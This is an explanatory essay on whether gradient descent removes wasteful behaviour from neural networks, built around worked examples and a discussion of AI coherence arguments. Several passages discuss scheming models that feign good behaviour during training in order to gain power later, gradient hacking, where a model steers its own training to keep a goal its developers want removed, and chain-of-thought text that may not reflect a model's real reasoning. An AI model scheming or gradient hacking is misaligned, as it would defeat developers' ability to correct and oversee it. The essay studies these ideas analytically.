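# Does gradient descent remove inefficient behaviour from neural networks?

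## How gradient descent changes a network, and three claims about waste

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems. Training starts with random internal settings, and gradient descent changes them a little at a time to reduce a measured error. A trained network can still be wasteful. It may compute results it never uses, retain behaviour that makes some of its answers worse, or write pages of reasoning before an answer it could have given immediately.

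Researchers disagree about how much of this waste training removes. Some expect it to remove all of the waste, some expect every finished model to retain some, and some think that certain kinds are never removed. The disagreement matters most in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because researchers there assume one of these answers in several of their arguments.

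### Parameters, loss and the update rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by some of the parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token.

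The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew by a tiny amount. The computer works out all the slopes together in a backward pass through the network, and then applies the update rule:

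new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, so the rule lowers a parameter when raising it would increase the loss.

A network with two parameters is enough to carry out one update by hand. Let the first layer multiply the input by w₁ and the second layer multiply the result by w₂. Say that w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, the input is 1 and the right answer is also 1. The network outputs 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which is too high by 1. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 1. For an input of 1, the slope for each parameter is twice the error times the other parameter, so it is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for w₁ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for w₂. A learning rate of 0.1 then gives:

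- w₁: 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8
- w₂: 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6

The output is now 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, and the loss has dropped from 1 to 0.0064. Both parameters moved in the same step, and w₂ moved twice as far because the loss was twice as sensitive to it. The next step will be much smaller because the slopes have shrunk along with the error. They are now about 0.10 and 0.29, so the parameters will change by about 0.01 and 0.03.

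Updates stop once the product of the two parameters is exactly 1, because the error and both slopes are then zero. They stop at 2 and 0.5, for example, and also at 100 and 0.01. The second pair seems an odd way to multiply by one, but the update rule does not move the network to a simpler pair, because a feature of the network affects the updates only through its effect on the loss.

Computing the gradient over a whole data set for every step would take far too long, so in practice the training program draws a small random sample, called a minibatch, and averages the slopes over its examples. If a minibatch has two examples, and they give slopes of +3 and −1 for some parameter, the parameter moves as though the slope were +1. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and its steps vary around the direction that the full data set would give. Many training runs also use weight decay,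 which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, whatever the data.

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation, such as detecting that a quotation mark is still open. Gradient descent has no separate operation for deleting a circuit, so a circuit disappears only if the updates to its individual parameters together remove it.

### The fixed cost of a forward pass

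Useless computation does not slow a standard network down, and training does not penalise it for taking time. The amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the network's size and the length of the input, regardless of whether its circuits do anything useful.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers, or blocks. As Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, describe the design, each token passes through every block exactly once, so the architecture itself sets a uniform budget per token. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a formula for that budget, counted in elementary arithmetic operations per token:

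cost of a forward pass = 2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (attention width)

N is the number of parameters, and the 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second term covers attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, 24 layers, an attention width of 2,048 and 2,048 tokens of context, the first term is 2 billion operations and the second is about 0.2 billion. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The formula does not include the values of the parameters.

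Suppose a network contains a circuit that works out the weekday of every date in a text, and no later layer uses the result. Setting the circuit's parameters to zero would save no time, since the hardware would still carry out the same multiplications, only with zeros. It would also leave the predictions and the loss unchanged, so in this sense ordinary training does not penalize computation.

Inefficient computation can still raise the loss indirectly, because a network has a limited number of layers and parameters, and whatever one circuit occupies is unavailable to others. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes training as a search for the best approximate solution within fixed limits on computation and memory. It argues that a network which finds its answers by trying out many candidates uses capacity that "could have been spent running a better policy".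 This inefficiency affects the parameter updates only if a better use of the capacity would lower the loss, so the weekday circuit does not raise the loss in a network with spare capacity.

Some unusual designs let a network vary how much computation it uses on each token. Rauba and colleagues describe one family that can stop processing a token early and is penalised during training for extra computation, or "pondering". In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead capped the number of tokens that certain layers may process, and let the network learn which tokens should skip those layers. Their best configuration sent only 12.5% of a sequence's tokens through each capped layer. Some of the resulting models matched the loss of ordinary transformers trained with the same total computation, and could generate text upwards of 50% faster.

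That is decent evidence that ordinary transformers do a lot of arithmetic that isn't needed for their predictions. It is less informative about what gradient descent does with such arithmetic when left alone, because the researchers fixed the cap before training began and gradient descent determined only where the remaining computation went.

### Models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes a chain of thought, the working text before its answer, uses more computation the more it writes, because each additional token requires another forward pass. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) therefore classes chain of thought as a simple form of adaptive computation. Useless text takes extra time and electricity, unlike a useless circuit, but this doesn't establish whether training reduces it.

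Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, which aims to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a program scores them. Suppose it writes four, and only one reaches the right answer. That response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. Gradient descent still makes the update. It makes the tokens of the successful response more likely, because that response scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens of the other three less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. But the score applies to the whole response, so the update also raises the probability of tokens in the successful response that didn't contribute to the answer.

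If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct response of 300 tokens receives the same reward as one of 3,000. Length matters only when developers include it in the reward or when a response runs out of room before reaching an answer. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) included length in the reward for a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. They let the model choose between answering at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length, rewarded a different response length for each choice, and set a hard token limit on each. On 500 mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, the average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy went from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model could therefore write about two fifths less, with perhaps a small loss of accuracy, but it took both a length-dependent reward and token limits to achieve this.

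### The three claims

Put baldly, the positions on what training does to waste are these:

- Training removes inefficient behaviour entirely. Each update changes every parameter that contributes to the waste in the direction that reduces it, and this goes on until nothing is left.
- Training removes inefficient behaviour only gradually. The push against it weakens as the waste becomes smaller or rarer, and training ends before the job is done, so a finished model still has some.
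- Training never removes inefficient behaviour. Waste that makes no difference to the loss or the reward gives gradient descent nothing to act on, however long training lasts.

These three claims appear in separate discussions, often as premises for some other conclusion, and nobody has debated them against each other. The AI safety company Conjecture comes closest to making the first. Its essay *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that part of a network almost certainly could not steer the network's own training, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter according to its exact effect on the loss and so "leaves no slack". But the essay also allows that a harmful circuit might last through an entire training run if it sat in a region where the loss is nearly flat, which is essentially the second claim.

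Work on other problems supports the third claim. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an obstacle to reverse-engineering trained networks, which is that many parameters play no part in the computation the network performs. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* is an essay on chains of thought whose author had expected reinforcement learning to make every token useful, but now thinks that useless tokens stay by default.

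These writers mean different things by waste. For Conjecture, it is a circuit that raises the loss. For Bushnaq and colleagues, it is parameters that the network's computation does not involve. In the essay on chains of thought, it is text that does not help the model reach its answer, and in the argument about inner search, it is computation that helps, but less than something else would in its place. Their claims about their own cases are compatible, but a conclusion about one kind of waste may not hold for another. The unqualified claim that "gradient descent removes inefficiency" makes it easy to confuse them.

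### What depends on the answer

One argument about deception relies on such a claim. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether a model might behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model has to think about its plan as well as its task, and Carlsmith counts these "speed costs" among the main reasons to doubt that training would produce it. This reason depends on the assumption that training penalises the extra thinking, but a forward pass takes the same time with or without it.

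Another claim concerns coherence, which roughly means that a system's choices serve consistent goals. An agent that pays a coin to swap an apple for a pear, and later pays a second coin to swap back, has lost two coins and gained nothing. Some writers on AI risk argue that training on difficult tasks removes losses of this kind, and that highly capable systems will therefore come to resemble agents with a single consistent set of preferences. That follows only if the losses lower the reward during training. If the training tasks never offer the second swap, an inconsistency between the two choices doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

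The claims also bear on how far people can trust what a model writes about its own thinking. Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to find out what a model is about to do and why. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that this text can look like a complete account of the model's computation, although its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it in training. If training removed every token the model did not need, a reader could assume that the model used everything it wrote, so a paragraph weighing an applicant's income would mean that income went into the decision. But if unneeded text survives, the paragraph may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage of training, and the model may have made the decision on other grounds.

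## What makes a behaviour inefficient, and what makes it locally so

The number that gradient descent lowers is called the training objective. In the simplest case it is just the loss. Weight decay adds a second term, and with plain SGD the sum is:

objective = loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squares of all parameters)

Here λ (lambda) is a small positive number that the developers choose. The slope of the second term for a parameter w is λ × w, so the pull towards zero is stronger for large parameters. In reinforcement learning, developers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward:

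reward = task score − α × number of tokens

The number α (alpha) is a price per token, and developers who don't care about length leave it at zero.

### Four kinds of waste

People call at least four different things inefficient, and each of them affects a different part of the objective, or no part at all.

| Kind of waste | Example | What it makes worse in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising behaviour | Expecting "However" at the start of a sentence too often | The loss |
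| Loss-neutral computation | Working out a weekday that no later layer uses | Nothing |
| Larger parameters than needed | Multiplying by 100 and then by 0.01 | The weight decay term, if there is one |
| More tokens or time than needed | Checking an easy sum six times before answering | The length penalty, if there is one |

Behaviour is loss-raising if the loss on the training data would be lower without it. Suppose that "However" opens 1% of the sentences in the training text, but a model gives it a probability of 5% at the start of every sentence. That leaves too little probability for the other words. If the model is otherwise accurate, its average loss at these positions is about 0.025 higher than it needs to be. Because the definition refers only to the training data, a bad answer isn't necessarily loss-raising. For example, repeating a popular myth lowers the loss if the myth is common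 enough in the training text.

Loss-neutral computation uses parameters, layers or tokens without changing the training loss. It can still raise the training objective when that includes weight decay. For example, a circuit that computes the day of the week needs some nonzero parameters, which increase the weight decay term. The increase depends on the size of the parameters, not the amount of computation, so a circuit with tiny parameters adds almost nothing to the term even if it spans half the network's layers.

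For oversized parameters, take the network with the two parameters w₁ and w₂ again. Its loss is zero with the pairs 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, and 100 and 0.01, but their sums of squares are 2, 4.25 and just over 10,000. Even while the network is still learning, the loss does nothing to even out such a pair. Each parameter's slope is twice the error times the other parameter, so in a very small step w₁² and w₂² change by the same amount:

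−4 × learning rate × error × w₁ × w₂

The difference between the two squares therefore stays at its initial value. With weight decay at λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference shrinks by about 0.2% per step and halves in roughly 350 steps. The two weights eventually settle at equal values whose product is 0.995 instead of 1, because this small shift reduces the weight decay penalty by more than it increases the error.

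A response is longer than necessary if a shorter one would have received the same task score. With a per-token penalty α of 0.0001, a correct answer worth 1 before the penalty receives 0.7 after 3,000 tokens and 0.97 after 300. Developers who train agents to act in an environment often use discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for each step before it arrives. A reward of 1 is then worth about 0.90 after ten steps and 0.37 after a hundred, so a detour reduces the discounted reward even without an explicit penalty.

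A behaviour can belong to several of these kinds at once. For example, an unnecessary paragraph of reasoning adds tokens, and it may also lead the model into a mistake that lowers the task score.

### Small steps and large reorganisations

A behaviour is locally inefficient if some arbitrarily small change of the parameters would make it less wasteful. Gradient descent has a reason to make that change only if it lowers the objective too. To see when an update reduces the waste, let W be some measure of it, such as the number of superfluous tokens. For a small learning rate, one update changes W by approximately:

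−learning rate × (slope of objective × slope of W, summed over all parameters)

Suppose W, the measure of waste, has a slope of 1 in each of two parameters. If the objective has slopes of 3 and −1, the products of the matching slopes sum to 2, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the waste by 0.2. If the objective has slopes of 1 and −3, the sum is −2 and the waste grows by 0.2. The waste can grow even when it makes the objective worse, because the same parameters may also do something useful, and the objective's slopes combine both effects. If the objective is flat, the waste stays the same.

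Some waste is inefficient by comparison with a very different solution, and no small change leads there. Imagine a delivery robot that drives around a long wall and earns a reward of 0.6. A gate in the wall would save it the detour and earn it 1, but the gate has a keypad, and a robot that goes there without entering the code earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the robot heads for the gate, and q the probability that it enters the code once it is there. With 1 minus the expected reward as the loss:

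loss = 1 − 0.6 × (1 − p) − p × q

The robot starts with p and q at zero, and its loss is 0.4. With both at 1 the loss would be zero. If p and q rise together, the loss goes through these values on the way:

| p and q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

Every small update that sends the robot towards the gate raises the loss, because going there lowers the loss only once q is above 0.6. Raising q alone doesn't change the loss while the robot never visits the gate. So gradient descent doesn't remove the detour, even though it is a large inefficiency.

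The barrier depends on what else the robot learns. If some of its other tasks involve keypads, q may rise above 0.6 for reasons unrelated to the wall, after which each small increase in p lowers the loss. A large network has many parameters and is usually learning many things at once, so a solution that looks unreachable along the direct path may be reachable by another route. It is therefore hard to be sure that any particular inefficiency is permanent.

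The same distinction applies to the argument that a network wastes capacity by searching through candidate answers. That argument compares two finished networks, but it doesn't show that there is a path from the searching network to the better one along which the loss keeps falling. Gradient descent needs such a path to get from one to the other.

### Five apples, two oranges, four apples

Arguments about AI coherence usually take their examples of waste from trading. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, debated in writing. Ngo asked what Yudkowsky meant by minds whose parts work well together, and Yudkowsky described an agent whose parts don't. It loses an apple by trading five apples for an item on Monday, the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then the oranges for four apples.

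The agent has lost an apple and gained nothing. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the five apples) is better in some respect and worse in none. Yudkowsky described training that removes such losses as making the agent's "little pieces" locally coherent. By "locally" he meant that one trade fits with the next, not that the parameters change by small amounts.

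Whether the loop counts as waste in training depends on the reward. If the reward is the number of apples at the end, the loop lowers it from 5 to 4, which is equivalent to raising a loss. If a shop rewards the agent only for being polite to customers, losing the apple doesn't change the reward. If the reward is one point per completed trade, the loop earns three points and training encourages it.

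Take the case where apples count. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the agent makes the purchase, the sale of the item and the final exchange, each time it has the chance. Then:

expected apples = 5 × (1 − a) + 4 × a × b × c

An agent that always makes all three trades ends with 4 apples. If a falls to 0.99, the average rises to 4.01, so the loop is locally inefficient and training reduces it. But the slopes for b and c are both positive at this point, because once the agent has bought the item, its best remaining option is to sell it and take the four apples. Training therefore works against Monday's purchase but supports both of Tuesday's trades.

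This calculation assumes that the agent meets all three offers during training and that the final count of apples affects the update to Monday's choice. Neither is true if the developers end each training episode on Monday evening. Suppose they train the two days separately. On Monday they score the item as worth six apples, so the purchase gains one. On Tuesday the agent starts with the item, they count only apples, and the two trades gain four. Training reinforces each day's trades, although the agent still loses an apple over the two days. Even within a single long episode, reinforcement learning has to divide credit among many actions, and may do so badly.

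Shared parameters can also keep the loop in place. Say the agent has one general tendency to buy things, and nine out of ten purchases gain it two apples, while the tenth is the loop, which loses it one. The average purchase then gains 1.7 apples, so training will move a parameter that controls the general tendency towards more buying, and the loop will become more frequent too. Training can begin to remove the loop separately only when the network has parameters that distinguish the bad purchase from the good ones.

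### Pressure from training and pressure from the agent itself

In this debate, a coherent agent is one that maximises expected utility. It assigns a value to every outcome, averages these values for each action, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome, and chooses the action with the highest average. According to coherence arguments, an agent that cannot be described in this way is open to losses like the missing apple. Concluding that training will make such an agent coherent requires a further claim about training.

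Yudkowsky made that claim conditionally, writing that "to the extent that the outer optimizer trains you out of" such trades, it also makes your behaviour approximate utility maximisation. The outer optimiser is the training procedure, not the agent's own planning. Earlier in the conversation, Ngo had asked why gradient descent should produce strong general agents of this type. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how hard one optimised and whether gradient descent could optimise a given system that hard. He suspected then that it could not optimise large transformers that hard, but added that he might be wrong.

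The general thesis has a similar condition. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* holds that if training or other optimisation is strong and general enough to reliably eliminate behaviour that is worse than some alternative that takes little computation to find, it should also eliminate any incoherence that a human could easily predict. The thesis is hard to dispute, but nearly all of its plausibility comes from that condition. The robot at the wall fails to find such an alternative, and so does the agent with separately scored days.

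Much of the disagreement concerns losses that training never covers. Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. If it ran for a month, it might forget what it was doing, because nothing in its training required a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that abilities often extend beyond the conditions that produced them. He recalled a language model that trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000, and Ngo agreed that a tenfold extension was unsurprising. Yudkowsky also argued by analogy that a system that learns to drive red cars will be close to being able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

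An agent could likewise learn from many other trades to keep track of its apples, and so avoid a loop it never encountered in training. Such generalisation may well happen, but we can rely on it less than on direct pressure, because the training objective would not correct the agent if it generalised differently.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes three ways that coherence arguments could affect a real system. An agent may have incentives to reform its own preferences, the process that produces the agent may favour coherence, or coherent agents may have an advantage over others. Gradient descent is an example of the second, and it works quite differently from the first.

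AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists several conditions that must hold for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect its inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to care, it must take the loss as a reason to become more coherent, and it must be in a position to alter its preferences. An agent may not meet the third condition. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, it will pay a little for each exchange around the circle, but each exchange is an improvement by its own standards, so it could conclude that losing the money was fine. AI Impacts accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence, but thinks it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

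Most of these conditions don't apply to gradient descent. The agent doesn't have to notice that an apple is missing, object to losing it or know how to change itself, because the training algorithm compares rewards and changes the parameters from outside. The size and frequency of the loss still matter, and the loss has to appear in the reward. So the list is a poor guide to the strength of the pressure from training, and an agent's indifference to its losses doesn't imply that training will preserve them.

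Outside pressure is also limited, because it pushes towards reward and only incidentally towards coherence. AI Impacts similarly argues that an agent's creators have a motive to bring its preferences into line with their own, and that it is unclear whether wanting coherence adds anything to this. If the creators score Monday's and Tuesday's trades by inconsistent standards, their training will produce inconsistent trades.

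The essay *Agency and Coherence* argues that gradient descent exerts less pressure towards coherence than living among scheming, coherent rivals would, but that this pressure still adds up with enough training. That is plausible for an inconsistency that slightly reduces reward in many episodes, but where the slope is zero, gradient descent exerts no pressure that could accumulate.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

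Training could also remove the loop without producing an agent that maximises expected utility. Such a maximiser has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values both exactly equally. If it values them equally, the smallest improvement to either makes it prefer that one. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two outcomes even after one improves. For example, it might prefer five apples to four, but have no preference between either amount and two oranges. It may then trade five apples for two oranges, and two oranges for four apples, without going against its preferences in either trade. This is Yudkowsky's loop without the unnamed item.

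Critics of coherence arguments point out that this agent can protect itself with a simple rule of never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up five apples, it refuses to take four and keeps its oranges. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as it knows which trades are coming, can work out its own later choices, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z). The agent still has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, so no single utility function describes it. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies and remain incoherent in the technical sense.

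Gradient descent may be more likely to remove such gaps than the agent's own reasoning would be. An ordinary reward is a single number, so if five apples earn more than four, two oranges cannot earn the same as both. If all of these choices come up often in training, at least one of the choices between oranges and apples will have a higher-reward option, and the updates will favour it. A gap is more likely to last if some of the choices never come up, if the differences in reward are very small, or if the developers design the reward to preserve it.

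The two pressures differ most clearly when an agent misses a gain. Suppose the agent keeps its five apples when someone offers two oranges for them. Had it accepted, it could later have exchanged the oranges for six apples. A short-sighted agent doesn't know this. It has turned down nothing it preferred, and missing the extra apple gives it no reason to revise its preferences.

The training algorithm can still respond to the missed gain. Suppose the agent takes the oranges in half of the episodes, by chance, and then accepts the six apples. The average reward is then 5.5. Episodes with the oranges score half an apple above the average and the others half an apple below, so the update makes taking the oranges more likely. The agent doesn't have to foresee anything, but it must sometimes take the oranges. If it always refuses them, every episode ends with five apples and there is no difference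 in reward to learn from.

Even this pressure doesn't always turn a gap into a settled preference. Imagine that in half of the training episodes a valuable second offer comes to agents that took the oranges, and in the other half an equally valuable one comes to agents that kept the apples. The agent can't tell in advance which kind of episode it is in. If it keeps the apples with probability p, it misses the second offer with this probability:

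0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

The result is the same for every p, so training doesn't favour any value of p. If 60% of the episodes favour the oranges, the probability of missing out becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × p, and training pushes p towards zero. The agent then always takes the oranges, which looks like a definite preference, but it still misses the better offer in 40% of the episodes. To do better, it would have to learn to predict which offers are coming.

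## Behaviour that raises the loss: the argument that it must disappear

The case for complete removal is strongest for behaviour that raises the loss, because gradient descent can follow the slope wherever a small change to the weights would lower the loss. The argument takes only a few lines of calculus, but it proves less than people often think.

### Why the loss keeps falling

The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each parameter changes at a rate of minus its slope. Its effect on the loss is the slope times the change, so it lowers the loss at a rate equal to the slope squared. Adding this up over all parameters gives:

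dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²

Here L is the loss, t is training time, ∇L is the gradient, and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of all the slopes. A sum of squares is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it keeps falling as long as any slope is nonzero.

The small network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 has slopes of 2 and 4, so its loss starts to fall at a rate of 4 + 16 = 20. For a step with a learning rate of 0.001, that predicts a drop of 0.02, and the actual drop is 0.0199. For a learning rate of 0.1 it predicts a drop of 2, which is impossible because the loss is only 1 and cannot go below zero. Real steps still lower the loss if they are small enough. Let K be an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. One step on the full data set then lowers the loss by at least:

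learning rate × (1 − learning rate × K/2) × ‖∇L‖²

This is positive for any learning rate below 2/K, unless the gradient is zero.

The argument for removal goes like this:

1. A behaviour raises the loss on the training data.
2. Some small change of the parameters would weaken it, and the loss would fall in proportion to the change.
3. The gradient is therefore not zero, because no small change can lower the loss in this way when all the slopes are zero.
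4. While the gradient is not zero, the loss keeps falling.
5. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the gradient must eventually approach zero. By then no behaviour that meets the second condition is left.

The argument holds for the model that overpredicts "However". The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a raw score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. At the start of a sentence, the slope of the average loss with respect to the "However" score is the predicted probability minus the true frequency, or 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Lowering the score reduces the slope, which reaches zero only when the predicted probability reaches 1%.

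### Millidge's argument about whole circuits

Beren Millidge, who wrote the Conjecture essay, applies this reasoning to circuits inside a large network to argue against the possibility of gradient hacking. Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* describes gradient hacking as a hypothetical case where a model deliberately thinks in ways that steer how gradient descent changes its parameters. Such a model might keep a goal that its developers were trying to train away.

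Millidge bases his argument on several properties of gradient descent. One is that it changes every parameter at once, so no part of a circuit is protected if the backward pass reaches it. Suppose the strength of a harmful signal is the product of three parameters: one that lets information into a circuit, one inside it, and one that passes the result on. All three start at 1, and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of signal. Each parameter then has a slope of 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 takes each to 0.95. The signal falls to 0.95³, or about 0.86, a drop of about 14%, although each parameter fell by only 5%. In the same step, gradient descent changes the parts of the network that receive the signal so that they respond to it less.

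Gradient descent also takes the steepest direction. If two parameters have slopes of 3 and 4, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.5 in the steepest direction, but by only 0.3 or 0.4 if it changes just one of them. Many other directions would lower the loss too, including some that make one part of the network worse and another part better. Millidge argues that gradient descent doesn't take those directions, so a harmful circuit can't survive by having its harm offset by improvements elsewhere.

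The gradient at each step depends only on the current parameters and data. If a circuit raises the loss now, the update is therefore the same whether or not the circuit lowered the loss earlier or will lower it later.

Finally, the update uses only first-order effects, the slopes of the loss at the network's present position. It ignores how changes to several parameters would interact and what the loss does further away. A sharp rise in the loss just ahead doesn't affect the slope at the present position, so gradient descent can still step towards it. This is a weakness in an optimiser, but Millidge thinks it makes gradient descent harder to manipulate, because a rise in loss has no influence on the update until it occurs.

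Millidge contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which randomly alter a population of candidates and keep the ones with the best scores. If an alteration lowers the loss by 0.05 through a useful circuit and raises it by 0.02 through a harmful one, the loss falls by 0.03 overall, so the algorithm will probably keep both changes. Gradient descent can strengthen the useful circuit and weaken the harmful one in the same step. Millidge expects that gradient hackers would show up much more clearly in networks trained by genetic algorithms.

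He is confident partly because he tried and failed to build small gradient hackers by hand, though he admits he may not have been creative enough. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, which summarises a discussion among researchers who tried the same thing, reports neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

The argument also requires the behaviour to raise the loss. Evan Hubinger, who thinks gradient hacking is more feasible than Ngo does, told him that the deceptive models he worried about would have practically perfect loss, so the loss would exert no pressure on them. Ngo replied that no model will score perfectly on tasks as complex as the real world, and that developers can always set harder ones. I don't think this settles it, because a particular behaviour can make no difference to the loss even when the model is far from perfect at its tasks.

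### Harmful parts tied to useful ones

Gradient descent can weaken a harmful circuit and strengthen a useful one in the same step only if they use different parameters. A parameter has a single slope, which adds up all of its effects, as with the agent whose one tendency to buy things covered both good and bad purchases. Take a parameter s that sets the strength of some behaviour. On 90% of the training examples the best value would be 1, and on the other 10% it would be 0:

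loss = 0.9 × (1 − s)² + 0.1 × s²

The slope is zero at s = 0.9, and training stops there. The behaviour keeps 90% of its full strength on the examples where it raises the loss, and these examples account for 0.081 of the remaining loss of 0.09. Lowering s would reduce the loss on these examples but increase it by more on the others.

The tie breaks if the network has another parameter, t, that can reduce the behaviour on the harmful examples alone:

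loss = 0.9 × (1 − s)² + 0.1 × (s − t)²

At s = 0.9 and t = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to t is −0.18, so gradient descent increases t. Both parameters end up at 1, where the loss is zero. Large networks have many parameters that might separate two cases like this, so permanent ties are probably less common in them than in small ones. This suggests that gradient descent removes more such behaviour in large networks, but it doesn't prove that every tie breaks.

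### Saddle points

The loss may also start with zero slope in the separating parameters. Suppose the network reduces the behaviour by t × u instead of t, and both t and u are zero. Raising either one alone doesn't change the loss, so both slopes are zero, and at s = 0.9 gradient flow stays where it is. But raising both to 0.1 would lower the loss from 0.09 to about 0.088. This is a saddle point, where all the slopes are zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. It is an exception to the second step of the argument because the loss falls in proportion to the square of the change.

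Training rarely ends at such a point. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved this for strict saddles, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The loss is smooth, so that its slopes and curvatures change without jumps.
- The learning rate is constant and below 1/K, where K again limits how fast the gradient changes.
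- The starting parameters are random, and no infinitely thin line or surface has a positive probability of containing them.

The probability of converging to any particular strict saddle is then zero. If all of the network's saddles are strict, there are at most countably many of them, and the run converges, it converges with probability 1 to a local minimum, a point where no sufficiently small change lowers the loss.

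An example from the paper shows why. The function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has a saddle at x = y = 0 and minima at y = 1 and y = −1. A run that starts with y at exactly zero converges to the saddle. If y is slightly off zero, a learning rate of 0.1 makes it grow by about 10% per step at first, so even a run that starts at y = 0.001 ends at a minimum. The starts that lead to the saddle all lie on the line y = 0, which a random start has no chance of hitting exactly.

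Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers all strict saddles together, including the whole lines of them that neural networks can have. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (Schaeffer and McCalla, 2019) raises the limit on the learning rate to 2/K and allows the rate to change during training. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) has a similar result for a method that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. A guarantee of escape does not mean that the escape is quick, as the survey *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) points out.

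Not every network meets the condition that saddles be strict. For example, a network might multiply its input by the same parameter w in three successive layers, and be trained to output 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is (w³ − 1)². If w starts at −0.5, gradient descent with small steps raises it towards 0, where both the slope and the curvature are zero. It stops there with a loss of 1, although w = 1 would give a loss of zero. The same happens from every negative starting value, so random initialisation doesn't prevent it.

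Mathematicians have proved that under these conditions gradient descent approaches a point where no small change lowers the loss. The parameter at s = 0.9 is at such a point, and so is the delivery robot that never tries the gate. Both keep behaviour that makes the loss higher than it could be.

### Whether networks get stuck

How much this matters depends on how often networks end up in bad local minima. Many researchers expect this to be rare in large networks, because a local minimum is a point where the loss doesn't fall in any direction, and a network with billions of parameters has a great many directions to rule out. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* gives this as one reason to suspect that "nothing too crazy happens in practice", though its author has no rigorous argument and would not rely on the existing convergence proofs.

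Small networks certainly do get stuck. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied a student network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. The teacher had 17 neurons, the units that make up a layer, so a student with 17 neurons could have copied it perfectly. They calculated the course of training from 10,000 random starts and counted how many of the student's neurons ended up pointing the wrong way:

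| Wrongly oriented neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect copy) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

When a neuron is wrongly oriented, the correctly oriented neurons adjust to offset the error it causes. The gradient is then zero, and turning the bad neuron slightly no longer reduces the loss. This is close to the opposite of what Millidge describes. Gradient descent does change the whole network at once, but here the changes to the other neurons keep the bad one in place.

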